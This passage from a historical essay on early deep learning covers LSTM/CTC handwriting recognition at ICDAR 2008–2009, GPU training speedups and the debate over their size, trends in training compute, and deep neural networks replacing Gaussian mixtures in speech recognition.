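Running large layers over every pixel would have been very slow, so the network started with small layers and shrank the image as it went up, much as a CNN does. The version for Arabic first cut the image into blocks three pixels wide and four high. Four LSTM layers of two cells each, one layer per direction, scanned the blocks, and a layer of six ordinary units combined the results. The network then grouped the results into larger blocks and repeated the process with 10 cells per direction, and again with 50. At the top, each position covered a region 18 pixels wide and 64 high. The network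 then summed each column, leaving a single row of positions along the word.

The network had 159,369 weights, about a tenth as many as Hinton's digit network. One pass through the 30,000 training images took about an hour on a desktop computer, and training took 85 passes, or three and a half days.

### Training without knowing where the letters are

At each position along the word, the network outputs a probability for every character. The training data include the correct word but don't mark which positions belong to which letter. Earlier recurrent networks needed a target at every step, so researchers typically used an HMM to supply the targets and made the network one component of a larger system.

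Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves and others introduced in 2006, removed the HMM. It adds one more possible output, a blank, which means "no letter here". CTC turns any sequence of outputs, called a path, into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. The blank also makes double letters possible, because the two t's in "letter" would merge if no blank came between them.

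The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its outputs at each step, and the probability of a word is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that produce it. Suppose the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and blank a probability of 0.4 at each of two steps.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | "a" | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| a | blank | "a" | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
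| blank | a | "a" | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| blank | blank | (nothing) | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

Three of the four paths produce "a", so its total probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84.

If "a" is the right answer, training should raise this total. CTC does this by comparing each output with the share of the total that comes from paths through it. The paths with "a" at step 1 have a combined probability of 0.60, which is 71% of 0.84. The network's output for "a" at that step is only 0.60, so the update raises it, with a strength set by the difference of 0.11. The network's current estimate of where the letter might be serves as the missing target. These estimates become sharper as training goes on.

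Listing every path is impossible for real words. A six-letter word without double letters has about two quadrillion paths over 100 steps. CTC avoids the list with a method borrowed from HMMs. It writes the target with blanks around every letter, so "a" becomes blank–a–blank, and keeps one running total for each of these places:

1. After the first step, the path can be at the opening blank (0.4) or at "a" (0.6).
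2. To be at "a" after the second step, it can have come from either place, which gives 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.60.
3. To be at the closing blank, it must have come from "a", which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Paths that end at "a" or at the closing blank have spelled the word, so its total probability is again 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. For the six-letter word, this method takes 13 running totals at each of 100 steps. A similar pass from the end of the word back to the beginning computes the other quantities needed for the gradient.

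The simplest way to read new text is to take the most probable output at every step, but this can give the wrong answer. If the two probabilities in the example are swapped, the most probable single path is two blanks, at 0.36, even though the paths that spell "a" have a total probability of 0.64. Graves and colleagues knew of no practical method that always finds the most probable text. The search is much easier when the answer has to come from a dictionary, and all the word competitions in 2009 supplied one.

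### The Arabic test of 2008

Graves and Schmidhuber first compared the complete system with other groups' work on data from the 2007 ICDAR Arabic contest. The task was to identify which of 937 Tunisian towns and villages was named in a handwritten image. More than 400 people had written the names on forms without lines or boxes. Most contest entries used HMMs.

The network identified 91.4% of the names correctly, compared with 87.2% for the contest's winner, a system from Siemens. Its error rate was a third lower. On a second set of names, written in the United Arab Emirates to test the effect of regional differences, the network scored 78.8% and the Siemens system 73.9%.

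This was not a competition win, because Graves and Schmidhuber had missed the deadline. The organisers agreed to run the finished network on their unpublished test images afterwards. The test was still blind in that Graves and Schmidhuber never had those images. But they had more time than the entrants and knew the score to beat, and a group that does badly in an informal test like this may not publish the result.

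The network worked from raw pixels, with no features designed for Arabic script. Neither researcher could read Arabic. At first they forgot that Arabic runs from right to left and trained the network on reversed transcriptions. The network got 17.8% of characters wrong, which fell to 10.7% after they corrected the mistake. Much of the result's appeal was that it didn't require expert knowledge, because HMM systems normally needed new features for a new alphabet.

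### The competitions of 2009

The following year the group entered four contests at ICDAR and won three. Graves gives the results in *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The table shows accuracies for Farsi and Arabic characters, converted from error rates. An "offline" system gets only an image of the writing, while an "online" system gets the recorded movement of the pen.

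| Contest | Task | LSTM network | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline Arabic | Town names | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Offline French | Words, 100-word dictionaries | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Offline French | Words, 1,612-word dictionary | 93.2% | 86.1% |
| Offline French | Words, 5,534-word dictionary | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Farsi/Arabic characters | Letters | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| Farsi/Arabic characters | Digits | 94.9% | 95.9% |
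| Online Arabic | Town names | 95.7% | 99.0% |

Seven groups submitted 17 systems to the offline Arabic contest. The three networks from Munich took the top three places and were also the fastest. The best one needed about 0.37 seconds per image, compared with 2.6 seconds for the best rival, from the French company A2iA.

This win partly repeated the 2008 result. The smallest of the three networks had 159,369 weights and scored 91.43% on the Tunisian images and 78.83% on those from the Emirates. All three numbers are identical to those from 2008, so the organisers had almost certainly reused their test images, and Graves had almost certainly entered the same network again. The contest did add a fair comparison, because the other groups had had two more years to improve. Their best score had risen only from 87.2% to 89.4%. The contest also showed that doubling the number of units in every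 hidden layer raised the network's score from 91.4% to 93.4%, though recognition took three times as long.

The French contest provides the best evidence. Its images came from RIMES, a collection of letters that about 1,300 volunteers had written to companies and public offices. There were about 44,000 words for training and 7,464 for testing. The organisers' report, *ICDAR 2009 Handwriting Recognition Competition* (Grosicki and El Abed, 2009), counts ten systems. The Munich group entered a single network and used it with all three sizes of dictionary.

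The network made roughly half as many errors as the runner-up, from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, at every dictionary size. Its lead grew from 1.9 percentage points with the small dictionaries to 7.8 with the largest. This is what one would expect if it was better at reading letters, because with a small dictionary even a system that reads letters poorly may recognize enough of them to identify the word. With the largest dictionary, the lead was about 580 words, while chance variation in the test sample would typically change the network's own error count by about 25. The deep belief network had led the SVM on MNIST by 15 digits.

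The third win, in a contest between four systems on isolated Farsi and Arabic characters, was much weaker. The network had the lowest error on letters, 8.1% against 8.7%, and the organisers declared it the winner. The gap is small but unlikely to be chance, because the test included 107,992 letters. On digits, however, the network came third out of four. A recurrent network's main strengths are using neighbouring letters as context and finding the boundaries between letters, and isolated characters give it little opportunity to do either.

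The group clearly lost the online Arabic contest. It tried a one-dimensional network that took the pen movements directly and a two-dimensional network that took them as an image. Both misread 4.3% of the town names, while the winning systems from VisionObjects misread 1.0% and ran at least eight times faster. Graves thought that separate labels for the different forms of each Arabic letter would probably have improved the result, as in the offline contest. That is plausible, but such labels require knowledge of Arabic, which the system was supposed not to need.

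### A comparison on equal terms

A competition ranks complete systems, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one did best. Graves and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in their 2009 journal article. They compared a bidirectional LSTM network trained with CTC against an HMM system on lines of English text, giving both the same preprocessing, hand-designed features, dictionary and language model. Several of them worked at the institute in Bern that distributed the two data sets, so the group had plenty of experience with HMMs for this task.

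| Data | HMM, words correct | LSTM with CTC, words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pen movements on a whiteboard | 65.0% | 79.7% |
| Scanned pages | 64.5% | 74.1% |

Inserted words lower the scores, as do wrong and missing words. The network results are averages over four training runs, each started from different random weights. The standard errors are 0.3 points on the whiteboard data and 0.8 on the scanned pages, so lucky starting weights cannot explain the difference.

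The language model, which scores how likely one word is to follow another, does not explain the network's lead either. With the 20,000-word dictionary, the network got 74.0% of the whiteboard words right without a language model, while the HMM got 65.0% with one. The network stayed ahead when the size of the dictionary changed.

Graves and colleagues also tried Microsoft's handwriting recogniser for tablet computers on the whiteboard text, and it scored 71.3%. Microsoft had trained it on different data and given it a more sophisticated language model, so this is only a rough indication that the network could compete with commercial products. In the HMM comparison, LSTM and CTC were tested only together, against a system that used neither and learned to model the appearance of the writing instead of learning directly to tell words apart. We can be fairly confident that the combination was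 better, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from LSTM's memory cells.

### How strong was the signal?

The 2009 wins were considerably stronger evidence that neural networks could beat established methods than the MNIST results of 2006, because other people had set the tasks and run the tests on unpublished images, and the margins on Arabic and French words were large. Much the same system worked on both scripts. Graves still chose the layer and block sizes for each task by hand, but he did not have to design features for each alphabet. IDSIA also did well in a Chinese handwriting competition in 2011.

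The results also did not fit well with the prevailing view that deep networks needed pretraining. These networks had several layers and ran over long sequences, yet they learned from random starting weights, and Graves found that the exact values of those weights made little difference. He agreed that adding levels made training harder, and used three levels of LSTM layers throughout. Still, a specialist in 2009 could have concluded that a better-designed unit might provide some of the benefits people sought from pretraining.

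Others had good reasons to be less impressed. Neural networks already had a long record in reading digits and cheques, so another success with handwriting was less surprising than one with photographs would have been. The competition tasks used single words or characters, and the word tasks came with a list of possible answers. All the wins came from one group. Progress on the Arabic benchmark then stalled. *The A2iA Arabic Handwritten Text Recognition System at the OpenHaRT2013 Evaluation*, by Kermorvant, Louradour and colleagues, describes recognition of isolated words from a small vocabulary as having reached a plateau in 2009.

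The audience was also small. Graves and Schmidhuber presented the 2008 result as a poster at NIPS, where an SVM researcher could have seen it, but appreciating it required some knowledge of handwriting recognition. An engineer or investor who followed only the science press had little chance of noticing it. The most useful clue for any of these readers was that HMMs were also the standard method in speech recognition, a much larger field with the same problem of matching a long signal to a short sequence of labels. If a network could replace HMMs in handwriting recognition, it was reasonable to ask whether one could also replace them in speech recognition.

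Two of the beaten groups later adopted the method. A2iA, the runner-up in the offline Arabic contest, was using LSTM networks directly on images by 2013, according to *The A2iA Arabic Handwritten Text Recognition System at the OpenHaRT2013 Evaluation* (Bluche, Louradour and colleagues, 2014). The LITIS laboratory in Rouen had misread 25.9% of the French words with the 1,612-word dictionary in 2009. *BLSTM-CTC Combination Strategies for Off-line Handwriting Recognition* (Mioulet, Bideault and colleagues, 2015) reports that the laboratory reduced this to 9.5% with LSTM and CTC, still above the Munich network's 6.8%. That improvement is good independent support for the method, but it came years too late to count as an early signal.

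LSTM and CTC became widely used in commercial speech recognition in the mid-2010s, and LSTM also became the basis of machine translation for a few years. From 2017 onwards, transformers replaced LSTM in most work on language. Transformers compare all parts of a sequence directly instead of passing information along step by step.

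## What changed when networks were trained on graphics cards?

Even the small networks of 2006 to 2008 took days to train on an ordinary computer, so it was hard to test whether a network a hundred times larger would do better. Between 2005 and 2009, several groups moved training to graphics cards. The first reported speedups were about threefold and the largest were more than a hundredfold, though the cards account for only part of the larger speedups.

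### Why neural networks suit a graphics card

Drawing a video game requires calculating the colours of about a million pixels many times a second, and the calculation for one pixel rarely depends on the result for another. A graphics card therefore has many simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. An ordinary processor has a few complicated cores and uses much of its circuitry to run a single sequence of instructions quickly.

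Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, which splits into sums that can be computed in parallel. Suppose a layer connects 784 pixels to 500 hidden units, and the computer processes 100 images together. Multiplying the 100 by 784 table of pixel values by the 784 by 500 table of weights gives 50,000 sums, one for each combination of image and unit. Each sum takes 784 multiplications and doesn't depend on the other sums. Backpropagation requires up to two more matrix products per layer, one to send the error signal back and one to work out the change to each weight.

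The bottleneck was the connection between the card and the computer's main memory. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports that sending two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices to the card, multiplying them and fetching the result took about 20 milliseconds, and that only 0.5% of this time was spent on computation. That percentage can't be right, because it implies 20 trillion operations per second on a card with a peak of less than one trillion. Even at its peak, the card would have needed about 2 milliseconds for the multiplication, or a tenth of the total. But moving the data probably did take most of the time.

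The remedy is to move data rarely. The weights stay on the card throughout training and return to main memory only at the end. The computer sends training examples in large batches, and the card works through each batch a few examples at a time without going back to main memory. This works well for neural networks because training uses the same weights repeatedly.

### From drawing triangles to CUDA

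The idea of training networks on graphics cards goes back at least to December 2003, the priority date of a Microsoft patent application by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning techniques*. Their 2005 paper, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, reported results from training a network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits.

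Graphics cards could then run only programs for drawing, so the researchers had to represent their matrices as pictures. Their program made the card draw a rectangle whose pixel "colours" were the results of the calculation. No pixel could use another pixel's value while the card was drawing, so adding up a long list of numbers took several rounds of drawing. The network needed about twenty different drawing programs.

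With 1,000 hidden units, an NVIDIA card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as basic code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor. Intel's tuned mathematics library made the same processor 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as the tuned code. With 200 hidden units, the processor running the tuned code was faster than the card. An ATI card trained seven times as fast as the basic code, but its arithmetic was less precise, and the resulting network made about twice as many errors.

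Steinkraus and colleagues nevertheless expected the cards' lead over processors to grow, because graphics cards were improving faster and the latest generation had doubled the speed of their program. One of the three researchers had seen several attempts to use special hardware for machine learning fail, typically because it was expensive, had poor software and was obsolete within a few years. Graphics cards avoided these problems because the games market paid for their development. A high-end card cost $200 to $500.

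CNNs needed one more step, because sliding a small filter across an image isn't directly a matrix multiplication. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) solved this by "unrolling" the image. A 5-by-5 filter fits into a 28-by-28 image in 576 positions. Copying the 25 pixels at each position into a row gives a 576-by-25 table, and multiplying it by a 25-by-50 table of weights applies 50 filters at once. The copied table takes about 18 times as much memory as the image, but the layer becomes a single large matrix product. This sped up CNNs on ordinary processors as well as on graphics cards.

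In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, which let people program its cards in an extended version of C. Programmers no longer had to write their calculations as graphics operations. A CUDA program divides its work into blocks. Each block runs on one section of the card, and its calculations can share a small, fast memory, so a program can load part of a matrix once and use it many times. NVIDIA also supplied a library for matrix arithmetic, so researchers could write much of a training program without knowing the hardware in detail.

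Graphics cards also sped up support vector machines (SVMs), a rival to neural networks. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled out SVMs and HMMs for graphics cards because they fetch too much data from memory. Three years later, in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008) trained SVMs 9 to 35 times as fast as the widely used program LIBSVM did on an ordinary processor. Faster hardware was therefore a reason to expect neural networks to take over only if they would gain more from it than SVMs, which was still an open question.

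### The Stanford experiment of 2009

Raina and colleagues at Stanford wanted to train deep belief networks with 100 million weights. By their rough count, earlier ones had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. They compared an NVIDIA GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores, with the 3.16 GHz dual-core processor in the same computer. The processor ran the faster of two highly tuned matrix libraries. The table shows how long each took to train a single RBM on one million small patches of photographs.

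| Weights in the RBM | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8.3 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

They thought the largest models should ideally be trained on tens of millions of examples. At these speeds, training on ten million would take 4.8 hours on the card and 14.5 days on the processor. With the card, a researcher could train the RBM, change a setting and train it again on the same day.

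Processing many examples at once was important. Steinkraus and colleagues had updated the weights after every image, so their card had to read all the weights from memory for each one. Raina and colleagues updated them after every 192 examples, so the card could use each weight many times after reading it. The drawback is that the weights change less often.

They also described a four-layer DBN with 96 million weights, in which each hidden unit was connected to only part of the layer below. The card was only about ten times as fast as the processor on such networks, which involve many small matrix products instead of a few large ones. Still, they reported that training a DBN of about 100 million weights now took around a day instead of several weeks.

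These results were all about speed. They showed that very large networks had become practical to train, but Raina and colleagues did not test whether a DBN with 100 million weights recognised anything better than one with 4 million. They argued partly by analogy with language modelling and spelling correction, where simple models trained on far more data had beaten more complex ones. That analogy supported using more data, but it supported using simple models at least as much.

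*Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, December 2009) reported even larger speedups for CNNs. The card, a GTX 285, had 30 sections, each working on a different training image. One of the largest networks, with inputs of 512 by 512 pixels, took 34 milliseconds per image on the card and 3.75 seconds on the processor, a 110-fold difference. Speedups for other networks ranged from 95 to 115 times.

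Scherer and Behnke also trained a network on the NORB data set, which has 24,300 stereo images for training and as many for testing. It misclassified 8.6% of the test images, but they did not compare this with any other method. They wrote that using CNNs to recognise objects in high-resolution photographs was still largely unexplored because training had taken too long.

### How much of the speedup came from the card?

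Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) at Intel soon challenged such figures in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*. They ran 14 common calculations on a GTX 280 graphics card and on Intel's own four-core Core i7-960, using code tuned for each. The card was only 2.5 times as fast on average, and slower on two of the 14. Intel sells processors, so it had an interest in this result, but the computer scientist David Black-Schaffer, in a lecture on graphics processors, judged the study quite honest.

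Lee and colleagues gave two reasons for the higher figures elsewhere. Some studies compared a powerful card with a weak processor, and many compared tuned code on the card with untuned code on the processor. The SVM work shows how much the second problem can matter. When classifying new examples, the card was 81 to 138 times as fast as LIBSVM, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as Catanzaro and colleagues' own processor program.

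The objection clearly applies to Scherer and Behnke, whose program used only one of their processor's four cores. Perfect use of all four would have cut the speedup from 110 times to about 28, and better use of the processor's vector instructions, which handle four numbers at once, might have cut it further. For convolution, the main operation in a CNN, Lee and colleagues found that the graphics card was only 2.8 times as fast as the processor.

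Raina and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using both of the processor's cores and a tuned library, but their largest speedups are also suspect. The speedup grew mainly because the processor became much less efficient, although they attributed it to the card's greater efficiency on large matrices. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, the number of weights rises 11-fold, the card's time 9-fold and the processor's time 42-fold. If the processor's time had risen only in proportion to the weights, the last speedup would have been about 19.

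Even that may overstate the card's advantage. Training an RBM takes roughly ten arithmetic operations per weight for each example, so on the largest RBM the card was performing about 260 billion operations per second and the processor 3.6 billion. Lee and colleagues measured 94 billion per second for matrix multiplication on the four-core Core i7. Two such cores might reach half that speed, which would make the card five or six times as fast. Real training code would rarely run that fast on a processor, so the hardware advantage was probably between 5 and 20 times.

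Lee and colleagues also left out the time needed to move data to and from the card. This makes the card look faster than it would be in many applications, but it makes little difference for a network whose weights stay on the card.

A researcher in 2009 could not buy the ideal processor code, however. Raina and colleagues measured the 73-fold difference on their own computer, using one of the best libraries available. Later experience also suggests that the practical savings were large. In 2012, researchers at Google used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a network with over a billion weights in a few days. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with four graphics cards each, a setup many more laboratories could afford. Their cards were newer than the GTX 280, and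 they also used very fast connections between the machines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graphics cards.

### What could an observer have extrapolated?

By 2009 the graphics cards' lead had grown, as predicted. A specialist could also have expected computing to keep getting cheaper, since chip performance had doubled about every two years for decades. At that pace, the same money buys nearly three times as much computing after three years. Together with the switch to graphics cards, this was enough to predict that an ordinary university group would soon be able to train networks with tens of millions of weights.

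By 2009, a single graphics card already had enough computing power to train the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The winner had 60 million weights, fewer than Stanford's largest deep belief network, though a convolutional network needs more arithmetic per weight because it applies each filter at many positions. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training the winner took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. One GTX 280 would have needed about three weeks for this at the speed it reached on the largest restricted Boltzmann machine. The card's one gigabyte of memory would have been a serious obstacle, but because the computing power was already available, cheaper chips can't fully explain why the breakthrough came in 2012.

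Later estimates show that the computing used for training began to grow much faster around this time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates for 123 milestone systems. Between 1952 and 2010, the computing used to train them doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with improvements in chips. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending rather than better hardware, so extrapolating only from falling prices would have badly underestimated it.

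By the end of 2011, the change probably couldn't have been seen from the trend line. Sevilla and colleagues found no obvious jump at the transition, and their results hardly changed if they started the new era in 2012 instead of 2010. When they fitted a single line to all systems from 1952 to 2011, the doubling time was still about 20 months.

The same analysis does contain a hint of faster growth. Adding the seven systems from 2010 and 2011 raised the end of the fitted line about 15-fold, whereas two more years at the old pace would have raised it about twofold. Several of the new systems were well above the old trend. But the individual estimates varied widely. Epoch AI's figures for two sets of image networks from the autumn of 2011, one for digits and one for traffic signs, differ by a factor of about 50. With so few systems and so much variation, a cautious analyst would have waited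 for more data.

Nobody had this data set in 2011. Sevilla and colleagues compiled it a decade later and chose many of the systems for their citations or historical importance, which an observer in 2011 could not have known. They expect most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of two, which is enough to establish the long-run trends.

The rapid growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by only 49% a year since 2023. The remaining growth has to come mainly from larger budgets. In 2009 it was easy to forecast cheaper chips but much harder to predict that anyone would pay for far larger training runs, because that depended on networks doing well at something with commercial value. Speech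 recognition was an obvious candidate, and researchers were starting to train speech models on graphics cards.

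## How did neural networks overtake the standard method in speech recognition?

Speech recognition was the first large field in which deep networks beat a well-established method. In 2009 a group in Toronto took a small lead on the TIMIT benchmark, and by August 2011 researchers at Microsoft had cut word errors on recorded telephone calls by a third. Both groups kept the hidden Markov model (HMM) and used a network to replace the part of the recogniser that scores each moment of sound.

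### The standard recogniser

A recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices called frames. A frame typically lasts 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10. The recogniser reduces each frame to about 39 numbers. Thirteen of them describe its loudness and mix of frequencies, and the rest describe how those 13 are changing.

Each speech sound has an HMM with three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end, and these HMMs link up to form words. Given a recording x, the recogniser looks for the words w that maximise p(x|w) × p(w). A language model supplies p(w), the probability that someone would say those words at all. The other factor comes from the best path through the states:

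p(x|w) ≈ max Π a(qₜ₋₁, qₜ) p(xₜ|qₜ)

Here qₜ is the state at frame t, a(qₜ₋₁, qₜ) is the probability of moving to it from the previous state, and p(xₜ|qₜ) measures how well the frame fits the state. This last number comes from the state's own Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves in 39 dimensions.

Speech sounds also change with their neighbours. The "t" in "tree" is different from the "t" in "stop", so recognisers used separate models for each sound in each context. With 40 sounds and one neighbour on each side, there are 64,000 combinations. Few of these occur often enough in the training recordings to learn from, so similar states share a mixture. Microsoft's recogniser for telephone calls had 9,304 of these shared states, called senones, with 40 bell curves each.

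### Replacing the Gaussian mixtures

In a hybrid recogniser, a single network does the work of all the mixtures. It takes in a frame along with several frames on either side and outputs a probability for every HMM state. This is the wrong way round for the HMM, which needs the probability of the frame given the state, but Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(xₜ|s) = p(s|xₜ) p(xₜ) / p(s)

The factor p(xₜ) is the same for every state and doesn't affect the choice of words, so the recogniser only has to divide each output by the state's share of the training frames. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.5 and a state of the sound "s" a probability of 0.3. If silence makes up 25% of the training frames and the "s" state 1%, their scores are 2 and 30, so the frame is much better evidence for "s". *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*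 (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011) found this step very important when the training recordings contained long silences.

Training the network required a correct state for every frame, and nobody labelled recordings in such detail. Researchers took the labels from an existing Gaussian recogniser, the kind of system the networks would soon replace, by having it find the best path through the states for a known transcript. Graves's handwriting networks had worked without an HMM, but keeping the HMM let a company swap in a network and leave the rest of its recogniser almost unchanged.

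The main attraction of a network is that it can use many frames at once, because it does not need its inputs to be independent. The usual Gaussian mixtures treat the input numbers as independent within each bell curve. This works tolerably for the 39 numbers of one frame, which engineers had designed to be roughly independent, but neighbouring frames overlap and are highly correlated.

In the early 1990s, hybrid systems that combined neural networks with hidden Markov models used networks with only one or two hidden layers, whose outputs represented speech sounds without context, according to *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012). Most people assumed that a network could not learn to distinguish thousands of senones, which are context-dependent units of speech. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*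 (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) adds that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could cope with training networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of speech.

Meanwhile, discriminative training improved the Gaussian systems. Their mixtures had at first been trained only to make the training recordings probable, and the new method adjusted them to score the correct transcript above the alternatives. Chang (2011), in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, quotes Microsoft's Dong Yu as saying that this put them ahead of neural networks on large vocabularies. *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), a book chapter by Microsoft researchers, reports that in 2009 Brian Kingsbury of IBM used similar training to cut a hybrid's word error rate from 34.0% to 27.7%, but that the hybrid still performed worse than the Gaussian system.

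### Small gains on TIMIT

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), returned to the hybrid with much deeper networks. They pretrained the layers as a stack of RBMs, as Hinton's group had done for digits, and fine-tuned them with backpropagation. The input was 11 frames, covering about an eighth of a second. The outputs were 183 states, three for each of TIMIT's 61 sound labels, regardless of the neighboring sounds. One pass of fine-tuning took about 13 minutes on a graphics card.

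The best network got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong, about 6% fewer errors than the best earlier method in the comparison, which dated from 1998 and got 24.4% wrong. Adding a second hidden layer helped considerably, but beyond four layers the test error only fluctuated between 23% and 24%.

This lead may be overstated in one way and understated in another. The 23.0% was the lowest of several scores on the test speakers. The network should have been chosen by its score on a separate set of speakers, and among the networks with printed scores, the one that did best on that set had a test error of 23.5%. But Mohamed and colleagues also left out the silences at the start and end of each recording, which are easy to recognise and which most other groups counted. Counting them would probably have lowered the 23.0% to about 22%.

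The following year, Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reported an error rate of 20.5% in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*. They replaced the bottom RBM with a variant that also models how nearby measurements vary together, and stacked eight hidden layers on top. Almost half of the apparent improvement from 23.0% came from a change in scoring. The new figure counted silences, which are easy to recognize, and the error rate scored the old way was 21.7%.

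Their table also included a stronger Gaussian system, which IBM researchers had brought down to 22.7% error in 2009 using techniques from large-vocabulary recognition. The network's error rate was about 10% lower, even though the Gaussian system used a better language model. But Gaussian systems kept improving on TIMIT too, and *Summary and Future Directions* reports 20.0% for the best of them. A speech researcher who followed only this benchmark could reasonably have concluded that the two methods were about equal.

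Microsoft's speech group, which was already working with the Toronto researchers, was more interested. It compared the 2009 network's errors with those of its own, quite different model of speech and found that the two systems tended to make different errors. Deng and colleagues later described the network's result as only slightly better than that model's, and said the difference in errors was one reason for further work.

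### Voice search

George Dahl, one of the Toronto students, joined Microsoft as an intern in June 2010 and worked on recognising what people said to a phone when searching for businesses and places in the United States. The recordings contained music, background speech, accents and hesitations, and the vocabulary had 65,000 words. Dahl and his colleagues trained their system on 24 hours of speech and counted a query as correct only if every word was right, though queries averaged only 2.1 words.

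Their most important change was to have the network output probabilities for all 761 senones. The table shows results on the development recordings, which they used to compare designs.

| Model | Hidden layers | Pretrained? | Queries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gaussian system | – | – | 65.5% |
| Network, states without context | 3 | Yes | 64.2% |
| Network, senones | 1 | No | 68.0% |
| Network, senones | 2 | No | 68.2% |
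| Network, senones | 2 | Yes | 69.5% |
| Network, senones | 5 | Yes | 70.3% |
| Network, senones, better training labels | 5 | Yes | 71.8% |

The network was less accurate than the Gaussian system when it used outputs like those used on TIMIT. With senones as outputs, even a network with one hidden layer and no pretraining was 2.5 points more accurate than the Gaussian system. That gain was 40% of the final lead, and the network was old-fashioned except for its size and outputs. Deeper layers added about two points more. A single layer with 16,000 units reached only 68.6% accuracy, although it had slightly more weights than the five-layer network.

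On the test recordings, the final system got 69.6% of queries right, compared with 63.8% for the Gaussian system with discriminative training and 60.4% without it. These gains of 5.8 and 9.2 percentage points amount to 16.0% and 23.2% fewer errors. The smaller gain is the relevant one, because any serious recogniser would have used discriminative training. It represents about 740 more correct answers on the 12,758 test queries, while chance would typically change a system's count by about 50.

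Dahl and colleagues also quoted a Gaussian system trained on 2,100 hours of speech, which got only 62.9% right. Their network beat it with about a hundredth of the data, but this is little evidence that networks are better, because their own Gaussian system had also beaten it with 24 hours. The 2,100-hour system had no discriminative training and learned mostly from automatically collected transcripts, about 10% of which were wrong.

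Training took about four days on one graphics card. It would have taken roughly four months on the processor in the same setup, because the card was about 30 times as fast.

### Telephone conversations

The larger gain came when the Microsoft researchers scaled the method up. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) applied it to Switchboard, a public benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. They used 309 hours of training speech and 9,304 senones, both about 12 or 13 times the amount in the voice search system. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, fell from 27.4% with a discriminatively trained Gaussian system to 18.5% with the network.

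*Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, a follow-up paper by Seide, Li and colleagues from the same year, breaks the improvement into steps.

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame | 29.4% |
| The same, with five more frames on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, same number of weights | 19.6% |
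| Training labels updated using the network | 18.6% |
| About two-thirds of the weights set to zero | 18.5% |

Most of the improvement came from depth. A shallow network with senone outputs and neighbouring frames made only about 6% fewer errors than the Gaussian system. Using seven layers with the same total of 45 million weights cut errors by another 24%, while widening the single layer to 16,000 units made almost no difference. Depth had helped much less on voice search, possibly because 24 hours of speech was too little to train the deeper layers, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

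People with longer vocal tracts produce lower resonances, and recognisers often corrected for this by stretching or compressing the frequency scale for each speaker. On one set of test calls, this correction removed 9% of the Gaussian system's errors and 7% of a shallow network's, but only 2% of the deep network's, which the researchers had not expected. The deep network had apparently learned to allow for most of these differences by itself. Speech engineers had worked for years on such corrections, so this was direct evidence that learned features could replace hand-designed ones in a mature field.

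The network also made 22 to 28% fewer errors on four other tests whose recordings were less like the training data, including mobile phone calls, voicemail and teleconferences. One possible flaw was that 36 of the 40 speakers in the calls used to develop the system also appeared in the training data. The main test shared no speakers with the training data, and the relative gain there was nearly the same.

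### How much did pretraining matter?

Pretraining had led the Toronto group to try neural networks on speech, and it helped on the TIMIT benchmark. Hinton and colleagues report an error rate of 22.4% for a pretrained network with six hidden layers and 23.4% for one that started from random weights.

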